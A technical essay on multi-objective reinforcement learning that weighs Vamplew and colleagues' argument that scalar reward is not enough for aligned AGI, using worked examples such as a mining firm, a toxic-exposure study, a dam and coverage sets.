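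This defence is weaker for an agent that optimises. If x and y vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, their average has a correlation of about 0.99 with the clinic's function. However, the average is higher for (1, 0.05) than for (0.5, 0.5), at 0.525 against 0.5, while the clinic's utility is lower, at 0.335 against 0.4. A forecaster would rarely notice the difference, but an agent that searches thousands of policies for the highest average will find and choose lopsided options like (1, 0.05) if they exist.

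### Starting from the user's utility

Diederik Roijers, Vamplew and their collaborators call their answer to these problems the utility-based approach. The designer first asks what the user would value, then decides what the agent has to learn. The reward vector records what happened, such as tonnes mined or hours of delay, and a separate utility function expresses how much the user values those results. The choice of algorithm depends on whether that function is linear, whether it applies to the result of each run or to the average over many runs, and whether anyone knows it before training.

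Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to problems with a single objective. Their main example is a mining company with contracts to deliver a certain amount of ore. It can carry on as usual or put most of its workers into risky exploration. If R is the amount it mines, its utility is

u(R) = dR − c(R) × (p + h)

where d is the price per unit, c(R) is 1 if the company breaches its contracts and 0 otherwise, p is the contractual penalty, and h is the cost of the damage to its reputation. There is one reward, the ore, but the threshold makes the utility nonlinear.

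Suppose the price is 10 per tonne, the contracts require 100 tonnes and the penalty for a breach is 200. Normal operations yield a certain 110 tonnes, for a utility of 1,100. Exploration yields 60 or 220 tonnes with equal probability, for an expected utility of 1,300 − h/2, where h is the reputational harm from a breach. The company should explore if h is less than 400. With a conventional reward, the engineers would have to fix h before training, although it is the number they know least about. Under the utility-based approach, the reward remains tonnes of ore and the managers can vary h.

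Vamplew and colleagues also discuss utilities outside the usual assumptions. An agent that should gather a target amount ω and then stop could have the utility −|ω − R|, which falls once R exceeds the target. An investor might care about the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which depends on the whole distribution of returns and fits neither SER nor ESR.

The approach depends on someone being able to specify the utility function. Keeney considered this the weakest part of decision analysis with several objectives, weaker than describing the problem or estimating the probabilities. A weighted sum requires fewer numbers, but someone must still choose the weights.

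### The toxic-exposure study

The simulated firm of Mertens and colleagues, with its three workers and three toxic tasks, shows how much the exact shape of a nonlinear utility can matter. A worker's average daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity, before some random noise:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
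| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility functions are sigmoids, S-shaped curves that stay near 1 for low doses, drop steeply around a threshold and level off near 0. For a monthly dose D, each worker contributes

1 / (1 + e^(0.02(D − 400)))

and the firm adds up the three contributions. A worker contributes 0.88 at a dose of 300, 0.5 at 400, 0.12 at 500 and 0.02 at 600. The daily function has the same form, with a steeper drop at 25. Mertens and colleagues applied the daily function under RSR and the monthly one under ESR and SER.

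The shape of the sigmoid explains why the program trained under SER sacrificed worker 3 to protect the other two. Beyond a dose of about 600, a worker has almost no utility left to lose, so total utility barely falls if that worker takes all the remaining poison. Without noise, a month with worker 3 always on task 1, worker 1 on task 2 and worker 2 on task 3 scores 1.98, compared with 1.5 for a month in which all three workers reach exactly 400.

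The same arithmetic casts doubt on the contrast between the SER and ESR programs. ESR used the same monthly function, and the daily noise is too small to change which of those two months scores higher. So the rotation learned under ESR, which kept all three workers near 400, was not the best policy under ESR. It looks more humane, probably because a different algorithm stopped at a different policy.

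Mertens and colleagues also trained a program on all three timescales at once. They multiplied the average daily utility, the utility of each month and the utility of the average month, so a policy had to do well on all three. They searched for good policies with an evolution strategy, which varies a population of policies and favours those that score well. This program put worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often than the SER program did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the firm can't keep everyone safe and needs more staff or better protection. An employer who looked only at the ESR or RSR results might miss this.

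The table supports part of that conclusion, because no rotation keeps all three workers below 400. But the sacrifice does not seem to be the best policy under the combined measure. Without noise, matching workers to tasks by skill scores about 11, while leaving worker 3 on task 1 every day scores about 8. The combined measure multiplies across timescales but adds across workers, so it does little to protect any one worker. If it multiplied across workers or took the minimum, a month that destroys one worker's health would score close to zero.

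With only three random seeds and 50 simulated months behind the comparison, the study's case for several timescales rests more on examples such as radiotherapy. Doctors split the radiation into sessions because the harm to nearby organs depends on the dose in each session, while the effect on the tumour depends on the total. Kim and colleagues have a formula for part of this problem:

g(E[f(G)])

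The function f turns the return vector of each run into several utilities, and g combines their averages over runs. If g is a plain sum, a program may leave a utility low because it is hard to raise, just as the firm neglected worker 3. Kim and colleagues use a curved g that favors raising the lowest utility. Their formula covers each run and the average over runs but does not account separately for each day.

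### Whether better features make utility linear again

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the firm measured the wrong thing. If harm matters, the agent's reward should measure harm instead of the dose, and harms can be added together. Work on successor features follows this idea. The agent learns the expected total of each of several features of its situation, and the reward for any task is a weighted sum of those features. The features can be as nonlinear as the designer likes. With one feature for every state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, a weighted sum can represent any reward that depends only on the state.

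Mertens and colleagues accept this reply for effects within a single step. Any utility that fits RSR becomes linear if the designer computes it at every step, adds it as an extra feature and gives it a weight of 1. For the car that collides with objects, the feature would be the risk of injury from each impact. In such cases, a weighted sum can still represent nonlinear utility if the designer chooses the right features.

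The reply fails when the effect depends on an accumulated total. Suppose the gatherer can bring home four baskets of fish or four bundles of wood in each half-day, and let f and w be the values of some new feature for a half-day of fishing and a half-day of gathering wood. A day of only fishing makes no meals, so f + f = 0. A day of only gathering wood also makes none, so w + w = 0. A day split evenly between them makes four meals, so f + w = 4. No feature of a single step can satisfy all three equations.

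Under ESR, the designer can use a scalar reward equal to the change in utility at each step, as long as the agent's state includes the running totals. Including the totals isn't enough under SER, because any daily score would give the gatherer's coin toss an expected value midway between the values of a day of only fish and a day of only wood. Both days are worth 0, but under SER the toss is worth more than either.

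## The critique by Vamplew and colleagues

Vamplew objected to weighted sums long before Silver and his co-authors wrote about reward. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that a system with several objectives should learn a set of policies that approximates the Pareto front, and that scalarisation has fundamental limitations for finding them. They also published three test problems with known Pareto fronts, so that other researchers could check what a method misses. Their claim was about algorithms and assumed that some problems have several objectives. Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested this claim more recently in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. They compared algorithms in small discrete environments and report that scalarisation often approximates the front poorly.

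Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley write in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post from January 2022, that Sutton told their group after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2018 Vamplew and four co-authors extended the argument for multiple objectives to ethics, calling the alignment of AI with human interests a multi-objective problem. According to the forum post, multi-objective work makes up less than 1 per cent of research on reinforcement learning.

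"Scalar reward is not enough", with twelve authors, came out as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in July 2022. Vamplew and colleagues claim that scalar reward can't account for some aspects of intelligence, in animals or in machines. They also claim that even if it could produce general intelligence, an agent that maximises one number without limit would be dangerous. Silver and his co-authors had imagined an agent that develops wide-ranging skills because it gets a reward for every round pebble it collects, which reminded the critics of the thought experiment in which a machine ruins the world to make paperclips. In the preprint, Vamplew and colleagues called scalar reward "undesirable" for building AGI. In the journal they use a stronger word, insufficient, but apply it only to building AGI that is aligned with human interests.

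Some readers of the preprint thought Vamplew and colleagues were attacking a straw man, since the reward-is-enough hypothesis mentions "reward" without saying it is scalar. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument, because Silver and his co-authors define reward as a scalar observation elsewhere in their article and cite Sutton's hypothesis, which is explicitly about a scalar.

### Whether the vector is the general case

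Vamplew and colleagues begin the theoretical part of their paper with three limitations of scalar reward: weighted sums can't reach some policies on the Pareto front, strict priorities have no scalar form, and an agent that sees only a weighted total can't prepare for a change in the weights. They then argue that vector rewards are the general case, because a method that handles any number of entries also handles one, while a method for one entry does not handle several.

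The inclusion is correct, but it proves little until someone shows that problems with several entries can't be converted into problems with one. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, are a well-known parallel. They read and write on tapes, and a machine with one tape is a special case of a machine with many. Yet both can compute exactly the same functions, because one long tape can hold the contents of all the others, so the extra tapes only save time.

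The journal version adds a reason to think that rewards are different: converting a vector into a number loses information. An agent that receives 8 can't tell whether the components were 5 and 3 or 4 and 4. If the user's utility function for a whole run is fixed in advance and the agent's state includes the running totals, the agent needs no reward beyond the change in utility. The components matter when the utility function may change, is not yet known, or applies to averages over many runs. These are good reasons to keep a vector, but Vamplew and colleagues argue for them separately, and the point that one is a special case of many doesn't strengthen them.

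Giving an agent more objectives does not settle which one to follow when they conflict, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) observe in *Alignment by Socialization*. They add that how the agent decides may matter as much as the objectives themselves. A reader raised a similar doubt in a comment on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a companion post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, one of whom is among the critique's twelve authors. The reader asked whether an agent that computes a vector V and then applies a function S to it is just doing ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V).

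In their post, Vamplew and colleagues concede most of this. They write that multi-objective learning does turn vectors into single numbers, but it does so inside the agent, after the agent has received the vector, whereas in the conventional method the designer does it beforehand. The reader who asked about S(V) thought this location was important because people can inspect V and can change S while the agent is running. Both are engineering advantages, and Sutton could accept them without giving up his view of what a goal is.

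One formal result supports the critics. Miura proved that, for goals stated as a set of acceptable policies, Markov rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than scalar ones. Bowling and colleagues discuss this result in their answer to people who doubt that one number could balance safety, punctuality and energy use in an autonomous taxi. They reply that the additional goals violate at least one of their axioms. Melvin Hausner had likewise obtained utilities with several dimensions in 1953 by dropping the continuity axiom. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper that compares the two positions, also reports Miura's finding that vector rewards can't express some sets of acceptable policies either, so neither format is fully general. Whether the additional goals that vector rewards can express are worth having depends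 on whether one accepts the axioms.

In the journal version, Vamplew and colleagues also add the argument that many objectives work on such different timescales that it is practically impossible to find a meaningful trade-off between them in a single step. Their example is that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward can produce this pattern if the agent's state includes its remaining energy. The penalty for hunger can be slight after a missed meal and severe near starvation, so an agent that has missed a meal will escape pain before it looks for food. Objectives with different discount factors would better support their conclusion, because Pitis proved that such objectives can't in general be combined into a Markov reward. The difference in urgency between pain and hunger doesn't show that an animal discounts them at different rates.

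### Perception, language and social life

Silver and his co-authors list seven abilities that they expect to emerge from maximising reward: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues agree about imitation and about knowledge and learning. Several rewards might help an agent acquire these more efficiently, but they aren't strictly necessary. They also accept that a scalar agent can generalise to new situations, and doubt only that it can generalise to new tasks or new preferences.

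Perception involves a trade-off because looking takes time and energy. In the preprint, Vamplew and colleagues remarked only that the relation between the time and energy used need not be linear or fixed. The journal version gives the example of an animal whose eyesight fades with age. When young, it does best to look carefully before deciding whether to fight or flee, but later it should flee sooner because a careful look takes too long. They think an agent with separate rewards for time and accuracy would adapt more readily.

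The example doesn't support Vamplew and colleagues. For the old animal, a second of delay is as dangerous as before, and a mistake is as harmful. But because its eyes have changed, a second of looking now improves its accuracy less. An agent with fixed weights on time and accuracy would also learn to flee sooner. Policies prepared in advance for other weights would help little, since the weights haven't changed.

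Vamplew and colleagues agree that maximising a scalar reward is sufficient for the development and use of language, and agents trained this way have invented codes with some of the structure of human language. But they argue that human speech is more complex because it has several purposes at once. For example, someone may want to persuade a friend and also keep the friend's trust. They think skill at this kind of speech is far more likely to come from a multi-objective approach.

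They give no experiment to support that judgement, and a long-term scalar return already gives an agent a reason to keep a friend's trust, since a friend who feels deceived will be harder to persuade next time. Today's language models are a rough test. Standard training on human feedback turns people's comparisons into one scalar reward, which *LEMUR* (2026) criticises because it can conflate distinct criteria. The models can still persuade, console and be tactful. They get most of their command of language from predicting human text, so their success doesn't prove that scalar reward is enough, but it does suggest that sophisticated speech doesn't need separate rewards.

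Vamplew and colleagues make a more technical argument about social intelligence. Agents that cooperate have different needs and must find a compromise that all of them accept. Their main evidence is that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, even if every agent's utility function is common knowledge.

A small game shows how the equilibrium can disappear. Two gatherers each spend the day either catching two baskets of fish or cutting two bundles of wood, and they share the whole harvest of x baskets and y bundles. The balancer has the utility xy, and the specialist has the utility x² + y².

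| | Harvest | Balancer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fish | (4, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| One fishes, one cuts wood | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 |
| Both cut wood | (0, 4) | 0 | 16 |

When each day counts separately, as under ESR, the specialist wants to match the balancer's choice, while the balancer wants their choices to differ. If both choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the game has an equilibrium.

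Under SER, the utilities apply to the average harvest. Two coin tosses give an average of (2, 2), which is worth 8 to the specialist. By fishing every day, the specialist can move the average to (3, 1), worth 10. The balancer then cuts wood every day, which restores (2, 2). Now the specialist does better by switching to wood, for (0, 4) and a utility of 16, so the balancer switches to fishing, and the switching never stops. Other odds don't change this. Whatever the balancer does, either fishing every day or cutting wood every day gives the specialist more than any mixture, and the balancer can always bring the average back to (2, 2).

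The payoff vectors and utility functions are the same in both versions, and the equilibrium disappears only when nonlinear utilities apply to average payoffs. The result therefore depends on SER, which breaks the independence axiom, rather than on having several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues also cite work by Igarashi and Roijers on how players form coalitions, in which stable groupings may fail to exist even with known linear utilities. A linear utility gives each player one number for every coalition, so the vectors can't be the cause. More likely, stable groupings can fail to exist because the players weigh the same criteria differently.

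Neither result is about how an agent becomes socially skilled. An agent that maximises a scalar could learn to negotiate in games that have no equilibrium, just as people do. The three-page summary that Vamplew and colleagues published in 2023 leaves out social intelligence and language, perhaps for lack of space.

### The evidence from animals

If intelligence requires several rewards, evolution should have given animals several, and Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence that it did. Animals have innate drives for food, water, sex and company. Regulating salt intake alone involves taste receptors, signals from the digestive system and detectors of the blood's concentration. In humans, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten values that recur across cultures, including security, benevolence and hedonism, and other researchers have found separate moral concerns for fairness, harm, loyalty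 and authority.

Vamplew and colleagues also look for a single reward signal in the brain and don't find one. The obvious candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger, but the brain releases it mainly when a reward is better than expected. Dopamine therefore appears to signal an error in the prediction of reward, and it drives learning in many parts of the brain, including those that handle sight, hearing and smell. They cite a model by Steven Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal: one for success in life generally, one for carrying out movements, and one for correcting errors in supervised learning. The preprint went further and ruled out oxytocin, serotonin and dopamine as universal reward signals. In the journal version, they allow that oxytocin and serotonin may ultimately depend on the dopamine system for their power to motivate.

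Vamplew and colleagues also concede that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people compare options, may hold something like a common currency. This would be a single scale on which the brain values food, drink and everything else, as a believer in scalar reward would predict. But they argue that the relative values change with context, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, and they think this limits any single-objective account.

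Varying exchange rates are easy to get from one fixed formula. Let h and t be an animal's shortages of food and water, and let its utility be

U = −(h² + t²)

Suppose a meal reduces h by 1 and a drink reduces t by 1. With h = 5 and t = 2, a meal raises utility by 25 − 16 = 9 and a drink by 4 − 1 = 3, so a meal is worth three drinks. With h = 2 and t = 5, a drink is worth three meals. The formula is the same in both cases, and if the state includes h and t, the change in U at each step is a Markov reward. The brain data are good evidence against fixed weights on food and water, but few biologists would have proposed such weights. The data are compatible with a scalar reward that depends on the animal's condition.

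There is another difficulty with using anatomy as evidence here. The hypothesis is that intelligence "can be understood as" serving the maximisation of reward, and behaviour can be understood that way whether or not any part of the brain computes the reward. Biological evidence therefore can't refute the hypothesis, but this also makes the hypothesis less informative. One commenter on the forum post by Vamplew and colleagues suggested replacing reward maximisation with the laws of physics throughout "Reward is enough", and thought its arguments would support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis just as well. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar but more constructive complaint, that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward for survival doesn't explain how the squirrel works and wouldn't help anyone build one.

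In their argument from animals, Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness. This seems to favour the other side, since a believer in scalar reward could say that all natural intelligence comes from maximising one quantity. But fitness is not a reward in the technical sense, because no animal receives it as a signal during its life and learns from it. The critics stress that reproduction need not be among an animal's goals. It follows from sex, parental care and other things the animal does want.

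Even the single objective is less simple than it looks. Brennan and colleagues model a population of agents that copy themselves. In 80 per cent of generations, only those that take action A leave copies, and in the other 20 per cent only those that take action B do. An individual that always chooses A has the best chance of success, 80 per cent, but if all of them do so, the whole population dies out the first time that B is the right choice. Let f be the share that takes A. Over a typical five generations, the population's growth is proportional to

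f × f × f × f × (1 − f)

This is zero for f = 1, about 0.03 for f = 0.5, and highest for f = 0.8, at about 0.08. The most successful population therefore splits its choices 80 to 20, although each member succeeds only 68 per cent of the time.

Selection in this model maximises one quantity, the long-run growth of the population, but the individuals it favours don't maximise their own expected success. An observer who watched them take both actions in the same situation might well conclude that they had two competing drives. The result holds only if all members face the same conditions and a wrong choice leaves no copies at all, which is harsher than most of nature. It is still a useful warning to both camps that the number of quantities evolution maximises is very weak evidence about how many objectives an animal has, or whether one reward could represent them.

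### Rewards that an agent makes for itself

Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution started from one criterion and produced creatures with many drives, and that an artificial agent might similarly construct internal rewards while maximising an external one. They explain that this would help the agent learn faster. The benefits of a nutrient arrive long after the meal, but its taste is immediate, so an animal that enjoys the taste learns faster what to eat. Similarly, a team of rovers looking for life on another planet would learn very slowly from one reward at the end of the mission, and much faster from small rewards for activities that tend to lead to a discovery. Experiments have shown that splitting one reward into several can speed up learning, particularly when the original reward is rare.

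They object only that the method is roundabout. The agent would have to modify its own internal structure, while designers who already know that several things matter can provide several rewards from the start. The need for self-modification seems overstated, since AlphaZero learned the value of controlling the king's side through ordinary training. But AlphaZero values such features only as signs of a likely win. The critics are right that a designer who wants an agent to care about safety for its own sake can't rely on it to discover safety as a means to something else.

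They also contend that several rewards are typically easier to specify than one scalar that covers everything. This is plausible for defining the individual rewards, since an engineer can define travel time and fuel consumption without deciding how to trade them off. But the trade-off still has to be set by the time the agent acts. Smith and colleagues, who favour several objectives, consider some choice of relative scale unavoidable and say that making the scales comparable, so that no objective dominates the rest, is an unsolved problem.

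In the journal version, Vamplew and colleagues concede that practical considerations of this kind are not an argument against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because the hypothesis is theoretical. The preprint lacked this concession. In the forum post, they had also acknowledged that slow learning from a rare reward does not contradict the hypothesis, and that multi-objective methods generally need more computation.

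A sceptical reader of that post asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. A co-author replied that a suitable scalar is very hard to specify, that the best trade-off is "very difficult, or perhaps impossible" to learn from it, and that an agent trained on it can't adjust when values change. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an article on serving people with differing values, is similarly cautious, claiming that separate rewards may help to produce aligned behaviour that is "difficult or impossible" to achieve with a scalar. Sutton's hypothesis is threatened only if a scalar makes this impossible, but difficulty may be reason enough for an engineer to keep the vector.

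## The case for keeping several utility functions

An engineer who keeps the reward as a vector can put off choosing a utility function until the agent has finished learning. In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for this. One is the unknown weights scenario, in which a public transport system has to balance travel time against pollution. Economists can convert both into money, but the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, and computing a new plan every morning may take too long. The operator would do better to compute a set of plans in advance that includes an optimal one for any price, then look up the right one each day.

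Vamplew and colleagues give a similar example in the journal version of their critique. A self-driving car has learned from a handcrafted reward that covers travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel then becomes much more expensive, the engineers have to rewrite the reward and retrain the car. If the car had learned policies for many weights, it could switch at once to one that uses less fuel. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also recommends adjusting the weights for fuel prices, but warns that someone still has to choose the weights before the car can drive, and that this choice needs the same checks as a reward function.

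In the decision support scenario, nobody can write the utility function down at any stage. A new train line would shorten journeys but spoil a beautiful view. One could estimate the loss from house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. So the planners look at a set of finished plans and pick one. (The survey also covers users whose nonlinear utility is known from the start, but they need only one policy.)

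A user who sees the alternatives may also realise that the obvious measure is wrong. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) lists nine Pareto-optimal policies for a truck in heavy traffic, which trade the cost of energy against the cost of the driver. The policy with the lowest total cost, 2.90 euros, drives at 1.4 metres per second, covers 371 metres and has a success rate of zero. The fastest policy costs 3.67 euros and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A manager who asked only for the lowest total cost would get the first policy. By comparing the policies, the manager can see that cost per metre is a better guide, and by that measure the first policy is more than four times as expensive as the fastest.

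When a decision affects many people, their utilities may differ. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that a utility function fixed in advance may reflect only the average preference and neglect minorities. A group could instead consult or vote on a set of learned policies, although this takes time and has all the known problems of voting. The policies must also be learned with an objective for everything that anyone affected cares about. Most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most research considers two to four, so even one objective for each of Schwartz's ten human values would be a lot.

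### Coverage sets

In multi-policy learning, the agent first learns a set of policies. The user then selects one, and the agent carries it out. The set should be as small as possible but contain an optimal policy for every utility function the user might turn out to have. For a class of utility functions, a set of policies is a coverage set if

for every u in the class, some policy π in the set has V(π, u) ≥ V(π′, u) for all policies π′

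where V(π, u) is the value of π to a user with utility u, under either SER or ESR. The less one assumes about u, the larger the class and the more policies the set may need.

Suppose a dam can be run in five ways, and each season it provides some power and irrigation. One way, the gamble, is to fill the lake to the brim, which gives plenty of both unless a storm forces the operators to drain it.

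| Policy | Outcome of a season | Average | Needed for linear u | Needed for monotone u, SER | Needed for monotone u, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power first | (9, 2) | (9, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Water first | (2, 9) | (2, 9) | yes | yes | yes |
| Balanced | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | no | yes | yes |
| Gamble | (8, 8) or (0, 0), even odds | (4, 4) | no | no | yes |
| Cautious | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | no | no | no |

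For a linear utility, let w be the weight on power and 1 − w the weight on irrigation. Power first scores 2 + 7w and water first scores 9 − 7w. Whatever w is, one of them scores at least 5.5, while the balanced policy always scores 5. These two policies are therefore enough for any linear utility, and Roijers and colleagues call such a set a convex coverage set.

If u only has to be monotone, the balanced policy is needed too, because someone who cares only about the smaller of the two amounts values that policy at 5 and the extreme policies at 2. Under SER, the coverage set is then the Pareto front, or a subset called the Pareto coverage set, which has one policy for each value vector on the front.

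Under ESR, average returns are no longer enough to decide which policies to discard. The gamble and the cautious policy both average (4, 4), but only the cautious one can be discarded, because the balanced policy gives more of both in every season. A user whose utility is the product of the two amounts values the gamble at 0.5 × 64 = 32, the balanced policy at 25 and the extreme ones at 18. As Hayes and colleagues explain, the agent can't calculate an expected utility before it knows u, so it must keep the whole distribution of returns for each policy.

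Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, propose one set for both criteria. Let F(a, b) be the probability that a policy yields at most a units of power and at most b of irrigation. One policy distributionally dominates another if its F is no higher at every (a, b) and it is strictly better on at least one objective taken alone. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. It always includes the Pareto front, because distributional dominance implies a better average. At the dam, it contains every policy except the cautious one.

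For ESR, however, Röpke and colleagues prove their guarantee only when more of one objective never makes the other more valuable to the user, which means the mixed second derivative of u is never positive. This excludes the gatherer, who needs fish and firewood together, and the product of the objectives, which their opening example uses as a patient's utility.

The restriction can matter in practice. Suppose the operators add a sixth policy, which tosses a coin each season between power first and water first. Its outcomes are (9, 2) and (2, 9), and it distributionally dominates the gamble, so the gamble drops out of the set. But the user with the product utility values the coin toss at only 18 and the gamble at 32. F measures the chance that both amounts are low, which is where the gamble does badly, and takes no direct account of the chance that both are high. (The coin toss also averages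 (5.5, 5.5), so under SER it makes the balanced policy unnecessary.)

These sets can become very large. In randomly generated problems with only 15 states, four actions and seven steps, the distributional undominated set of Röpke and colleagues averaged 639 policies. About 3 per cent were on the Pareto front and about 1 per cent were optimal for some weights. Learning the set took 17 hours on average, although real problems may have more structure than random ones. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents another method for learning policies that are optimal in this distributional sense, and reports good results on several benchmarks.

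Nobody can compare 639 policies by eye. One solution in the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues is to ask the user to compare a few pairs of policies, then fit a model of the utility function u to the answers. The agent then has an estimate of u, but one based on the user's choices between actual policies.

Training a separate policy for every possible utility function would be wasteful, so Vamplew and colleagues recommend a single neural network that takes the state and the utility function's parameters as inputs. Experience with one set of parameters then also improves the agent's estimates for the others. Besides weights, the parameters could include the discount factor or the user's aversion to risk, which engineers normally fix before training without showing the user what difference they make.

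### When the user has no single utility function

So far, the user has had one utility function that the agent didn't know, but the user may not have one. Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice. Their everyday example is a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A scalar reward assigns each a number, so either one ranks higher or they are equal, as the completeness axiom requires. Abel and colleagues don't want to abandon reward, but they think designers should know what they give up when they specify one.

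A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone indifferent between two holidays would choose whichever one came with an extra ten euros. Someone who can't compare them will usually still be unable to choose.

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out in 2004 what remains of expected utility without completeness. They kept transitivity, independence and a somewhat stronger form of continuity. Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

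p is at least as good as q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U.

If the functions disagree, the person has no preference either way.

The proof is geometric. With a finite list of outcomes, a lottery is a list of probabilities, and switching from q to p changes the list by p − q. Independence implies that whether the switch is an improvement depends only on the direction of p − q. Any combination of improvements is also an improvement, so the improving directions form a convex cone, and continuity implies that the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to one utility function. If preferences are complete, the cone must contain every direction or its opposite, so it is itself a half-space and one utility function is enough.

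Suppose the operators of the dam have two utility functions in U, one with weights of 0.7 on power and 0.3 on irrigation, and the other with the weights reversed. The power-first policy scores 6.9 under the first function and 4.1 under the second, while the water-first policy scores 4.1 and 6.9, so neither is better under both. Raising the power-first policy to (10, 3) increases its scores to 7.9 and 5.1, but the second function still ranks the water-first policy higher. Both functions rank the balanced policy, which scores 5 under each, above the cautious one, which scores 4 under each.

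An agent with such preferences should reject any option that another option beats on every function in U. The theorem doesn't rank the remaining options, so the designer has to add a rule for choosing among them. The agent could pick at random, refer the choice to a human, or keep to the current policy unless a change scores higher on every function, as the economist Truman Bewley proposed for a related problem.

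It could also choose the policy whose lowest score is highest, which is the balanced one if coin tosses are not allowed. But this rule depends on the units of each utility function. Multiplying the first function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the lowest scores become 4.1 for power first, 6.9 for water first and 5 for the balanced policy, so the rule chooses water first.

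Deciding one step at a time is also risky. An agent that has (10, 3) could swap it for (2, 9), which is not worse, and then swap that for (9, 2), which is again not worse. It would end up with less of both than it started with. An agent that compares whole policies before the run avoids this, because a plan that ends at (9, 2) scores lower under both functions than one that stays at (10, 3).

A defender of scalar reward can reasonably reply that an agent maximising the average of the two functions would also act acceptably, because it would never choose an option that both functions rate below another. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can respect all of a person's preferences, even if they are incomplete. But such a function also ranks options that the person leaves unranked. Incompleteness is therefore a stronger objection to Sutton's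 hypothesis as an account of what people mean by goals than to scalar reward as a way of training agents.

### Choosing a scalar reward later

A defender of scalar reward can also accept that preferences change but deny that this requires a vector reward. The simplest way to handle changing fuel prices is to include the price in the state. A car trained on many fuel prices, with a single reward that subtracts the current cost of fuel, will learn to use less fuel when it is expensive. This fully handles the fuel example, provided that the engineers foresaw which prices or preferences would change.

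Successor features require less foresight. Once someone supplies weights, the agent can use the expected feature totals of each learned policy to calculate that policy's value. It can then combine the policies through generalised policy improvement: in each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. The result is at least as good as the best stored policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* considers the technique promising when the utility function is linear. However, the expected feature totals are an expected return vector with features as the objectives, so the agent has learned from a vector even if the user supplies a scalar reward at the end.

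Reward-free learning is a more serious alternative. The agent explores without any reward, learns how its actions affect which states it will reach, and works out a policy when it receives a reward function. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat learning for unknown linear weights as a special case of reward-free learning, because a reward-free agent prepares for any function of state and action, not just weighted sums of known objectives. In the method they adapt, one network maps each state-action pair to a list of numbers. Multiplying each list by the reward for its pair and averaging the results gives a code for the reward function, which a second network uses to choose actions. The agent can then handle a new reward function by computing a new code, without further training.

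When Chen and colleagues applied the existing method unchanged, it did worse than multi-objective methods. They think an agent without rewards explores too little of what will matter later. When they used reward vectors during training to guide exploration, the modified method outperformed the leading multi-objective methods on a standard set of benchmarks. This is good evidence for combining the two approaches, but weaker evidence that an agent can do without reward vectors, since the successful version used them.

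Chen and colleagues tested only weighted sums. In principle, reward-free learning also covers every utility that applies to single steps, including nonlinear ones. Utilities that apply to the total of a run are harder. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward can always choose the other one and get a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. No reward function of state and action supplied afterwards can fix this, because the agent can't tell the two cases apart.

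Under ESR, but not SER, adding running totals to the state solves the problem, as it did for the gatherer. A reward-free agent could then, in principle, prepare for every utility function of those totals. But someone has to choose before training which totals the agent will track, and that choice amounts to listing objectives. Vamplew and Foale add that the agent must keep measuring these totals after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. A robot trained with thermal cameras and motion sensors may not have them once deployed.

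## Whether weighted sums miss good policies

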